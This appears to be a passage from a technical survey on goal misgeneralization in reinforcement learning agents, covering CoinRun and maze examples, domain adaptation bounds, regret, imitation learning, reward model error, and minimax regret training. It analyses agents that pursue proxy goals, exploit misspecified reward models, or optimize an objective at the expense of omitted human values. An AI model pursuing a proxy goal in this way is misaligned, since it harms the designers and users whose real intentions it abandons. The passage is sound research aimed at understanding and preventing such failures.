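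The two rules could describe what two different designers want, as in the ten-cell maze. One wants the agent to get the coin, and the other wants it to take the most direct route to the end of the level. The agent's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 0.8 here, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Unlabelled deployment levels don't help, because they show that the coins have moved but not whether the designer wants the agent to get them. Methods that reweight the training levels to resemble the new ones don't help either, for the same reason.

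Stronger assumptions can help, though sometimes the learner still needs a very large number of examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume that the source and target are very closely related and that some hypothesis in a small class makes no errors on the target. Even then, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they show that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from deployment, which are often much easier to collect than labels.

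### Making the distributions match

Many adaptation methods try to remove the divergence by learning a representation (a set of features computed from the input) that has the same distribution in both conditions. A classifier then uses only these features. A divergence term of 0 and a small source error do not guarantee success.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that interval. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. A rule that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right, so λ is 0. Suppose a new representation adds 1 to each training input and subtracts 1 from each deployment input. Both sets of inputs are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their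 distributions match, but every point has opposite labels in training and deployment. Any classifier's training and deployment error rates then add up to 1, so the new representation has raised λ from 0 to 1. Detecting this increase requires deployment labels.

In the coin example, a representation that keeps the walls and drops the coin has the same effect. Its distribution is the same in both conditions, so half the divergence falls from 0.8 to 0. But the best rule that uses only the walls is to keep right, which is wrong in 80 per cent of deployment levels, so λ rises from 0 to 0.8. The right-going agent's bound is still 0.8, but all of it now comes from λ, which cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. A network that has learned to ignore the coin may produce such a representation by itself. Anyone who measured the shift in that network's features would find none, but only because the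 features omit the coin, so the result would be falsely reassuring.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on error for such methods. If a representation has the same distribution in both conditions, the source and target errors must add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label frequencies. This divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Detours are the correct choice in none of the training levels and 80 per cent of the deployment levels, so the divergence is 0.61 and the two errors must add up to at least about 0.3. The true minimum is 0.8, so the bound is loose, but it shows that a perfect match is harmful here whatever classifier is used. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) notes that if the source error is 0, all of this error must occur at deployment.

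Zhao and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they adapted networks between datasets of digit images that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the new images rose quickly at first and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training images kept improving.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives another example, which is even closer to a proxy goal. Training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and deployment points lie in the other two quarters. Suppose the label says whether a point is in the right half. A classifier can use either the horizontal or the vertical position and make no errors in training, because the training points in the right half are exactly those in the lower half. Each position taken alone also has the same distribution in training and deployment, so source error and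 divergence are 0 for both classifiers. But at deployment the points in the right half are those in the upper half, so the classifier that uses the horizontal position is always correct and the one that uses the vertical position is always wrong.

### Bounds that depend on what training produces

To distinguish the agents, a bound needs information about the particular hypothesis or about how the learner chooses among hypotheses. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) covers several such results. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a weighted collection of hypotheses, and some of them replace the largest disagreement between any pair with the average disagreement under those weights. This removes the influence of unlikely hypotheses such as the contrarian one. But if nearly all the weight is on right-going agents, they hardly ever disagree, and the disagreement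 term is close to 0 even though their error is 0.8. The rest of the error has to be covered by a term that nobody can estimate without deployment labels, and most of the bounds in the survey contain such a term. So agreement between repeated training runs is no evidence that the agents have the intended goal.

Some newer methods bound the error of one trained classifier. *ODD* (2025) builds on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg, which searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on training data and disagrees with it as much as possible at deployment. The method assumes that the true labels disagree with the first classifier no more than the second classifier does. For the right-going agent, the second classifier is the coin-seeking agent, and vice versa. Their disagreement is 0.8, so this approach also gives both agents the same bound.

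The bound that Chen and Xia derive from their measure of concept shift does differ between the two agents. The target error is at most the sum of the source error, the covariate shift multiplied by a factor for how sharply the hypothesis's output changes with its input, and the concept shift multiplied by a factor for the loss. Suppose the distance between a level that needs a detour and one that doesn't is 1, no other differences count, and the loss for a wrong choice is 1. In the simplest version of their measures, covariate shift and concept shift are then both 0.8. The right-going agent's output never changes, so its covariate shift factor is 0 and its bound is 0.8. The coin-seeking agent's output changes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1, so its factor is 1 and its bound is 1.6. The agent that ignores the coin gets the lower bound because the covariate shift factor is smaller for a rule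 that responds less to changes in its input, even changes it should respond to.

The bound can still be useful for ordinary prediction. When Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others, the estimated bound closely followed the actual errors. However, their estimate uses labelled examples from deployment.

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a guarantee directly on an inductive bias. Many models may fit the training distribution equally well, and the paper assumes that the true one is the simplest by some measure, such as the sum of the squared weights. The learner minimizes its training error plus a penalty for complexity. If the true model is simpler than every rival by at least a fixed gap, and some technical conditions hold, the learner's excess error at deployment shrinks roughly in proportion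 to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The guarantee is weaker when the gap is small.

Ge and colleagues give some evidence for the assumption. An image generator trained on pictures of circles with only four of the eight combinations of background, colour and size also produced correct pictures for the other four. In a simplified version of the task, networks they trained to give wrong outputs for the unseen combinations had larger weights than the network that generalized correctly.

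For CoinRun, the reverse of this assumption may hold. Koch and colleagues suspected that their agents learned to go right because that is simple in terms of actions. If going right is also simpler by the learner's measure, the same reasoning implies that training on more levels of the same kind will bring the learner closer to the rule of going right.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when this changes. They treat a learner as choosing the model p that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

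L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example due to the model's imperfect predictions. If two models predict the training labels perfectly, D(p) is 0 for both, and the simpler one is preferred for any N.

Suppose the coin-seeking rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the right-going rule, and 2 per cent of training levels need a detour. A model that ignores the coin can at best assign a detour a probability of 2 per cent in every level, so it needs about 0.14 extra bits per level. The coin-seeking rule then gives the shorter total description after about 7,100 levels. If only 0.1 per cent of levels need a detour, this takes about 88,000 levels, and if none do, the right-going rule always gives the shorter description.

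Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits in which the shape, the colour and a small watermark all helped to predict the label. As the amount of data grew, the features the networks relied on changed in the order the theory predicted. The theory covers supervised learning, and it predicts which rule a model will learn but does not bound the error. Applying it to a game-playing agent would require estimating how many bits each goal requires for that particular network and training method.

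### The case for a worst-case warning

The original bound has a good defence. Before deployment, a designer who knows only that the agent made no training errors cannot tell whether it seeks the coin or goes right. Any bound on the error that holds in both cases must be at least 0.8, because one of the two agents has that error. The impossibility theorems show that a better learning method could not remove this uncertainty without more information about the goal. On this view, the bound is rightly high because the training levels left the goal undetermined, and the designer could respond by including levels that distinguish the two goals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point when it says that "data collection is part of the theorem".

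The defence works well for the two-hypothesis class, where half the divergence is the increase in the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this same increase, from α to β, to define their kind of shift.

With a larger class, the same warning applies to almost any change. Suppose the only difference at deployment is that every level has a green sky, which no training level had. Both agents still choose correctly in every level, but a network could also represent "keep right unless the sky is green". This rule fits the training data too, so the bound is 1. Few designers would worry as much about this rule as about the one that ignores the coin. They could leave it out of the class, but then the warning would cover only the goals they included, and choosing those goals requires a judgement about what training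 is likely to produce.

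## Why is prediction error a poor measure of pursuing the wrong outcome?

Domain adaptation bounds limit how often a predictor is wrong. But an agent takes many actions in a row, and one mistake can ruin the outcome while ten other mistakes have no effect on it.

Suppose a level lasts 100 steps, and the intended policy needs all of them to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin lies at the far end of a high ledge, and the only way up is to jump at step 60. Policy A runs right and clears the obstacles as the intended policy does, but it doesn't make that jump, so it runs along the ground to the end of the level and earns nothing. Policy B makes ten pointless hops on flat ground, but they don't slow it down, and it gets the coin. In the 100 situations that the intended policy meets, A would choose the wrong action once and B ten times. A therefore has an error rate of 1 per cent and a return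 of 0, while B has an error rate of 10 per cent and a return of 10.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two driving models that predicted steering about equally well on recorded data. One crashed in every trial, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most of its trips. On the recorded data, the model that crashed had made a large error during one turn, which was a sign of the problem, but averaging the errors hid it.

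Agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulator of their surroundings, have the same problem. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state, but only six matter for the task. Two models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the first, which had noise only on the irrelevant numbers, and 37 per cent of the time with the second, which also had noise on the relevant ones. Across 55 models, success correlated at −0.25 with total error and at −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

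The relevant numbers depend on the task, and Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of equally accurate models could reverse when the task changed. Using their better measure therefore requires knowing the goal. If the goal is to reach the end of the level, the measure would give the coin's position no weight.

### Weighing each mistake by its cost

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) prove in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives each action a weight equal to what it gains or loses. Let V(s) be the return that a reference policy π would still collect from situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the return if the agent takes action a there and π takes over afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). If J is the expected return, then for any other policy π′ in a task of T steps

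J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) ]

where the sum runs over the steps that π′ takes. Kakade and Langford state the lemma for rewards that count for less the later they come, but the reasoning is the same. Each advantage equals, on average, the reward at that step plus the change in V from one situation to the next. When we add up the steps, the changes in V cancel except for the starting value, which is J(π). What remains is the return of π′ minus the return of π.

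With the intended policy as the reference, V is 10 just before the jump. Policy A doesn't jump, which puts the coin out of reach in the time left, so this action has an advantage of −10. Its later actions make no difference, so the other 99 advantages are 0. Policy B's hops also have an advantage of 0. The lemma gives the exact losses, 10 for A and 0 for B.

The lemma sums advantages over the situations the new policy encounters, which may differ from those the reference policy encounters. Policy A's action differs from the intended policy's once along the intended route, but may differ 41 times along its own route, because an agent pursuing the coin would turn back at every step from 61 to 100, even though it would be too late.

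Kakade and Langford call a related problem a "measure mismatch". A policy can have almost no room to improve in the situations it visits, even though a better policy would earn more return in situations the first rarely reaches. Their bound on the remaining loss therefore includes the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation and how often the current one does. Policy A never climbs the ledge, so its ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

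### Error that grows with the square of the horizon

In imitation learning, a learner trains on a record of what an expert did in each situation and tries to do the same. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's regret can grow with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with an average probability of ε in the situations the expert meets. Then

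total cost of learner ≤ total cost of expert + T²ε

With T = 100 steps and an error ε of 1 per cent, the extra cost is at most T²ε = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. But the total cost over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this cap by writing the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

The bound contains T squared because there are T chances to make a mistake, and a mistake may put the learner in unfamiliar situations where it incurs the full cost for up to T steps. If the learner had an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step and never recovered, its expected cost over 100 steps would be about 37. The bound allows for a higher cost because ε is an average over steps. A policy that is always wrong on the first step, but right in the other 99 situations the expert meets, also has an error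 of 1 per cent. If it cannot recover from the first step, its cost is 100.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a version of this bound for tasks where the total reward is at most R, in which the loss is at most about R × T × ε. For policy A this is 10 × 100 × 0.01 = 10, which is what A loses. For policy B it is 10 × 100 × 0.1 = 100, ten times the points available in the level, though B loses none. The bound ranks the two policies in the same wrong order as the error rate does.

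A better bound is possible if mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner then loses at most uTε more points than the expert. Here ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself meets, and u is the most points any single action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, a learner with an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps loses at most 1 extra point. However, u covers every action the learner could have taken in those situations. Policies A and B both pass the place for the jump, where a wrong action loses 10 points, so u is 10 for both, even though B makes mistakes only where they do no harm.

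In many cases, the growth with the square of the horizon can also be avoided. Foster and colleagues study learners that minimize the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner picks one rule for all steps from a finite set that includes the expert's. After n demonstrations, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most roughly R × log(number of rules) / n, however long the task is. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did no worse in longer episodes. But the guarantee assumes that the expert gave its demonstrations in the environment where the learner will act, so it doesn't apply if the coin has moved since the demonstrations.

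### Why there is no fixed deployment distribution

Ben-David and colleagues' bound compares the training inputs with one fixed distribution of deployment inputs. There is no such distribution over the 100 steps, because the agent's earlier actions partly determine its later inputs. After step 60, policy B's inputs show the top of the ledge, while policy A's show the ground below it. Applying the bound to A's deployment inputs requires running A first, and the result doesn't apply to B.

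*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates "feedback-driven covariate shift" with a car that learns to drive from a human's recorded decisions. A human who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly, and the car learns to repeat its last action. If it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues argue that covariate shift is enough to explain such failures in earlier experiments, because the learner could observe all the relevant variables. Earlier researchers had blamed the learner's confusion about what causes the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues also point out that the usual corrections for covariate shift are circular here, because they need samples from the deployment distribution, which depends on a policy that doesn't exist until the correction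 is finished.

They distinguish three regimes of difficulty:

- In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough data then brings the error down to zero.
- In the middle regime, it can't, but no situation is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert. Plain imitation then has an extra cost of at most TCuε. With 100 steps, an error of 1 per cent, C = 5 and u = 1, this is 5 instead of 100.
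- In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert's policy and reaches situations that the expert never visits. C is then infinite, and the square of the horizon returns unless the expert is available to say what to do there.

If the distribution of levels is fixed, we can legitimately treat a whole level as the input and the agent's whole run as the output, even though the distribution of situations within a level isn't fixed. But we then have to decide when a run counts as wrong. If any departure from the intended run is an error, policies A and B are both wrong in this level. If we count the points lost instead, we are measuring regret.

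### Small reward errors and large regret

Designers often train a reward model instead of writing a reward function by hand. The model learns to predict reward from examples or from people's choices, and designers then train an agent to maximize the predicted reward. They may hope that an accurate reward model will produce an agent with low regret.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which this fails badly. An agent waits in a common state, where it earns 0 per step and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the final state, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

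Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01 and M is 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the reward model is right about the other two states but gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, perhaps because people value being on the way to a large reward. An agent that stays in the intermediate state forever gets 5 predicted points per step, while the intended rounds get about 1.03. The agent that maximizes predicted reward therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get. But on the intended policy's route, the reward model is wrong by 6 points at one step in 102, which is an average error of 0.06 on a scale that runs up to 100.

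Their theorem covers any reward function that mixes the true reward with each state's long-run value, as long as value's share of the mixture stays above some fixed minimum. If M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough, the best policy for the mixture is the worst one for the true reward. A second theorem shows how such a mixture can arise. If people compare single steps by where each one leads, a standard method trained on unlimited comparisons that link all the states learns the value function instead of the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove the harm only for their three-state example, but they expect it more widely where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the low-reward states on the way to them are easy to stay in.

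A limit on the reward model's error does give a guarantee if it holds in every state. If the model is never wrong by more than δ, its estimate of any policy's average reward is off by at most δ. The agent's policy has at least as high an average reward under the model as the intended policy, so its true average is at most 2δ lower. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) has a related result for a method that generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Its regret bound grows with the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. However, a test set can estimate an average error but can't rule out a large error in a state it doesn't contain.

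Later work on language models supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from one distribution of answers, while the policy that maximizes it produces another, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to evaluate the reward model. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a general benchmark was a much worse predictor than accuracy on training-set prompts of which reward model would train the better language model. Accuracy can mislead even without a change of distribution. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy levels, some reward model with the higher accuracy improves the true reward much more slowly than some model with the lower one. This happens because the more accurate model gives the initial policy's answers nearly equal scores,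 which leaves the policy little to learn from.

These results concern a wrong reward function. In CoinRun the reward function is right, but we can treat a proxy goal in the same way. A function that gives 10 points for reaching the end of the level matches the real one on every training level, so its error there is 0. In the level with the ledge, the best policy under this function misses all 10 points of the real reward.

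### Two regrets instead of one

Regret on the intended goal identifies that an agent has failed without saying how. We also need its regret on the proxy goal, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible return if the proxy were the reward. For the three agents in the ten-cell maze, let the proxy pay 1 point for the corner, as the intended goal does for the cheese, and suppose an episode ends at the first dead end the agent enters:

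| Agent | Regret on intended goal | Regret on proxy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | 0 | 0.9 |
| Seeks the corner | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stands still unless the cheese is in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both failing agents have high regret on the intended goal, so only regret on the proxy goal distinguishes them. It is high in a capability failure and low in goal misgeneralization. In the level with the ledge, policy A shows goal misgeneralization, with a regret of 10 on the coin and 0 on reaching the end.

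Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can allow this combination. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. The corner-seeking agent then loses only 0.01 in training, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return might stop with this agent. At deployment, the same agent loses 0.9 on the intended goal and nothing on the proxy. For returns between 0 and 1, they prove that such a policy exists whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem does not give the probability that training will produce such a policy.

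Both regrets have to come from levels where the goals conflict, because the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking agents have zero regret on both goals in the original training mazes. Failures can also be partial. An agent that heads for the corner but gets lost half the time has a proxy regret of 0.5, which is neither clearly a goal failure nor clearly a capability failure. Finally, someone has to propose the proxy, so this description needs the same limits on what counts as a goal as the agents-and-devices definition.

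### Does competence make the worst case worse?

Langosco and colleagues warn that competence makes a wrong goal more dangerous, citing *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). That paper models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so the robot has to take from one attribute to keep increasing another.

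Suppose a video site has ad revenue x and user well-being y, with x + y at most 0, and that the person's utility is −(2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ). The robot's objective includes only revenue. The site starts with x = −2 and y = 2, which gives a utility of −4.25. Raising revenue to 0 lowers well-being to 0 but improves utility to −2. If the robot continues to x = 5 and y = −5, utility falls to about −32, and at x = 10 and y = −10 it is about −1,024. Making the robot more capable of raising revenue therefore helps up to a point and then does more and more damage.

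Their main theorem gives conditions under which utility falls below any level one cares to name:

- The robot pushes its own objective all the way to the maximum, or without limit if there is none.
- For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall low enough.

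The proof takes the state with the highest proxy score among those with utility above the chosen level. From there, the robot can always trade a little of an omitted attribute for a little of a mentioned one. The state that maximizes the proxy must therefore have utility below the chosen level.

The last condition is easy to miss. If well-being on the video site can't fall below −1, the robot stops at x = 1 and y = −1 with a utility of −2.5, which is better than where it started. CoinRun is an even clearer exception. No policy can earn less than 0 in that game, so an agent that runs past the coin does no worse than one stuck against a wall, and competence did not make the worst case worse. Competence can do so when pursuing the proxy uses up something the designer values and the designer's utility can fall far. The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues a fixed objective to the limit,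 while a trained agent may pursue its proxy much less thoroughly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the comparison with incompetence explicit. In their model, an agent that acts without any knowledge of its environment does useless but harmless things, while a very capable agent with an arbitrary objective usually produces a terrible outcome. They then ask how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above a safety threshold V. If p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which such an agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, and q is a measure of how well an arbitrary objective does, the requirement is at least

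(1/p) × [ V log(V/q) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, this comes to about 2.3 million bits. The requirement is so large because the objective has to rank many possible outcomes correctly, in case most of them are unattainable. Under a mild condition, though, some objective with very little information provably still does better than ignorance if the agent's optimization is weak enough.

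The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The basic theorem assumes that the values of outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a similar one. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share a value, but learning about one group still gives no information about another. The setting also assumes that ignorant behaviour is harmless, which is plausible for a coding agent that can't get a change accepted but much less plausible for a car that steers at random.

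### What regret still leaves out

Regret avoids the problems that made the error rate misleading. It weights a missed jump and a pointless hop by how much return each one loses, covers the situations that the agent's own actions lead to, and accounts for recovery from mistakes. If we can run the agent in deployment levels with the right reward, we don't need a bound on regret, because we can measure the agent's return and compare it with the best possible return.

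However, using the lemma before deployment requires the intended goal's values in situations that never occurred in training. The critic from training can be wrong about these values. In CoinRun, the critic gave a high value to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. Summing such a critic's estimates over policy A's 100 steps could give a regret close to 0 for an agent that loses all 10 points.

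## Would a category defined by goals describe the failure better?

The definitions of covariate, label and concept shift don't mention goals. Machine-learning researchers have other names for failures that appear in new conditions. Some fit the corner-seeking agent more closely, but they don't mention goals either. A definition from 2025 does, describing a shift by how it affects two goals, the intended one and a proxy.

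### Subpopulations, shortcuts and habits

In a subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups in the data change while the examples within each group stay the same. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1 per cent of the cases in a common group and 80 per cent of those in a rare one. If the rare group grows from 1 to 50 per cent of the data, the overall error rises from about 1.8 to 40.5 per cent. The corner-seeking agent fits this pattern if mazes with the cheese in the corner are one group and all other mazes are the other. However, somebody has to choose the groups, and the definition of subpopulation shift gives no reason to divide mazes by the cheese's position rather than by the colour of the floor. The category also doesn't distinguish an agent that walks to the empty corner from one that gets lost, since both fail in the same group.

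Shortcut learning is one reason a group does worse. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the target that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares the CoinRun agent to a medical classifier that also gave the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, because it relied on signs of which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of pneumonia.

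The comparison leaves out what the CoinRun agent does with its shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization similar to shortcut learning, but they emphasize shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. In the corner mazes, a shortcut policy might be "alternate between up and right", which fails when a wall is in the way. "Reach the corner" is a shortcut reward function, and an agent that pursues it can get around walls it has never seen.

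In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a machine learning training procedure as underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. Training on corner mazes is underspecified because it could return an agent that seeks the cheese or one that seeks the corner. But it could also return the agent that stands still in unfamiliar mazes, so underspecification covers capability failures too.

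*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a goal-specific version of the idea, in which training can't distinguish between two utility functions. The misgeneralizing agent in the proof models everything about the world correctly except the utility function, so ignorance can't explain its failure.

Policy confounding differs from the other categories because the agent itself creates the misleading correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain in *Bad Habits* that an agent tries various actions before settling on one policy, and then meets the same sequences of situations repeatedly. Some observations then correlate with reward only because of what the agent usually does beforehand. Suppose a maze agent runs on a battery and has learned to recharge before it enters the east wing. Its battery is then never low in the east wing, so it loses nothing if it stops checking its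 charge there. If a blocked corridor later forces it to enter by another door, it may run out of power.

The agent's own routine, not the level generator, linked the east wing to a full battery, and the habit fails even in a familiar maze once something pushes the agent off its usual path. Policy confounding therefore explains how an agent's experience can become narrow even when its levels are varied. *Breaking Habits* (2025) treats out-of-trajectory generalization, the problem this creates, as a special case of generalizing to a new distribution. But the stranded agent isn't pursuing another goal, and policy confounding isn't needed to explain the original corner mazes, because the generator put the cheese in the corner whatever the agent did.

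### Levels that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues start by classifying levels for a given intended goal and proxy goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a regret of more than C on the intended goal.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing for the proxy "reach the corner". A maze where the cheese lies on every shortest route to the corner is also non-distinguishing, because an agent that takes a shortest route collects the cheese on the way. If there are two shortest routes and the cheese lies on only one, the maze is distinguishing. An agent heading for the corner may still happen to take the route with the cheese, so the category's full name is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

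The two goals play different roles in these definitions. The classification depends on whether training in a level could discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy at the expense of the intended goal. If the cheese is halfway to the corner, an agent that stops at the cheese does badly on the proxy, but this doesn't make the level distinguishing.

If C is 0, every level belongs to one of the two classes. With a larger C, some levels may belong to neither. For example, if a corner-seeking agent can lose at most 0.5 points in some level, that level is distinguishing for C = 0.4 but belongs to neither class for C = 0.9.

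A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift raises the share of C-distinguishing levels from α to β, and all the other levels are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on shifts where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

This is a subpopulation shift whose groups are defined by a pair of goals. The goals provide the missing reason for grouping mazes by where the cheese is. The fit isn't exact, because the definition also allows the levels within each group to change. If α is 0, one group is missing from training altogether, so the shift involves a difference in support as well as in the groups' proportions.

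The conditions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* are stricter. They allow no distinguishing levels in training, and they require a new environment in which every policy that is best for the proxy fails on the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only that at least one such policy fails in each distinguishing level. Their definition is therefore easier to satisfy, but satisfying it gives less reason to expect failure.

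### Two theorems

The first theorem generalizes the result that ordinary training might stop with a corner-seeking agent. Suppose returns on both goals lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose expected return over a fixed distribution of levels is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, then training might produce a policy that, at deployment, is optimal for the proxy and has regret greater than β × C on the intended goal.

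The proof builds such a policy level by level. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy is optimal for both the proxy and the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C on the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 point in each of these levels, which make up only a fraction α of training, so its training loss is at most α.

With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 at deployment. Better optimization would rule out this policy as long as α is above 0, because a perfectly trained policy gets every distinguishing level in the training distribution right. If α is 0, even perfect training would not rule it out.

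The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, an objective that Leonard Savage proposed for decision problems in 1951. For each policy, an adversary picks the distribution of levels that gives the highest expected regret, and the goal of training is to find the policy for which this maximum is lowest. A corner-seeking agent has no regret in mazes with the cheese in the corner, so the adversary would pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learned to follow it.

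Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best on this objective has a regret of at most ε under any deployment distribution. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that sees the whole level can be optimal in every level at once. Setting ε = 0.01 therefore excludes the policy that loses more than 0.9.

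If the adversary's choice falls short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound on regret rises only from ε to ε + η. Hidden information is more of a problem. Suppose the agent can't see the cheese and has time to search only one of the ten dead ends where it could be. Its best protection against the adversary is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.9 compared with an agent that knows where to go. The bound has to allow for this unavoidable regret.

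The adversary needs to maximize regret rather than minimize return because some mazes have walls all round the cheese. Every agent earns 0 in such a maze. An adversary that minimized return would choose one, and training would then not favor the cheese-seeking agent. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing one, because every agent's regret there is also 0.

The second proof doesn't use the proxy goal. The theorem limits every kind of regret, including the regret of an agent that gets stuck against a wall, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that any policy robust to all possible shifts must be a minimax regret policy. The guarantee is therefore strong because the requirement is strong, and a training method that met the requirement would also prevent capability failures. The goal-based category helps explain why ordinary training may fail, but the guarantee doesn't depend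 on it.

### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds. In each world, one program generated mostly non-distinguishing levels and another generated mostly distinguishing ones. The second program supplied a share α of the training levels and all the test levels, so β was close to 1. The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1 for comparison.

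| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training became robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1 per cent |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10 per cent |

In Cheese on a Dish, non-distinguishing levels have the cheese and the dish in the same cell. In Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The ordinary method, domain randomization, draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution. Below the shares in the table, agents trained this way did badly on the intended goal in the test levels but still did well on the proxy, so they had kept their skills.

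The thresholds show how the first theorem applies in practice. An agent that ignores the cheese in 5 per cent of training levels loses up to 0.05 of its expected return, and training in Cheese in the Corner evidently left a loss of about that size uncorrected. In Cheese on a Dish, the uncorrected loss was much smaller, and substantially longer training reduced it a little further. Koch and colleagues had already found that 2 per cent made a large difference in CoinRun. No single percentage is safe for all environments, and the definition doesn't predict the threshold.

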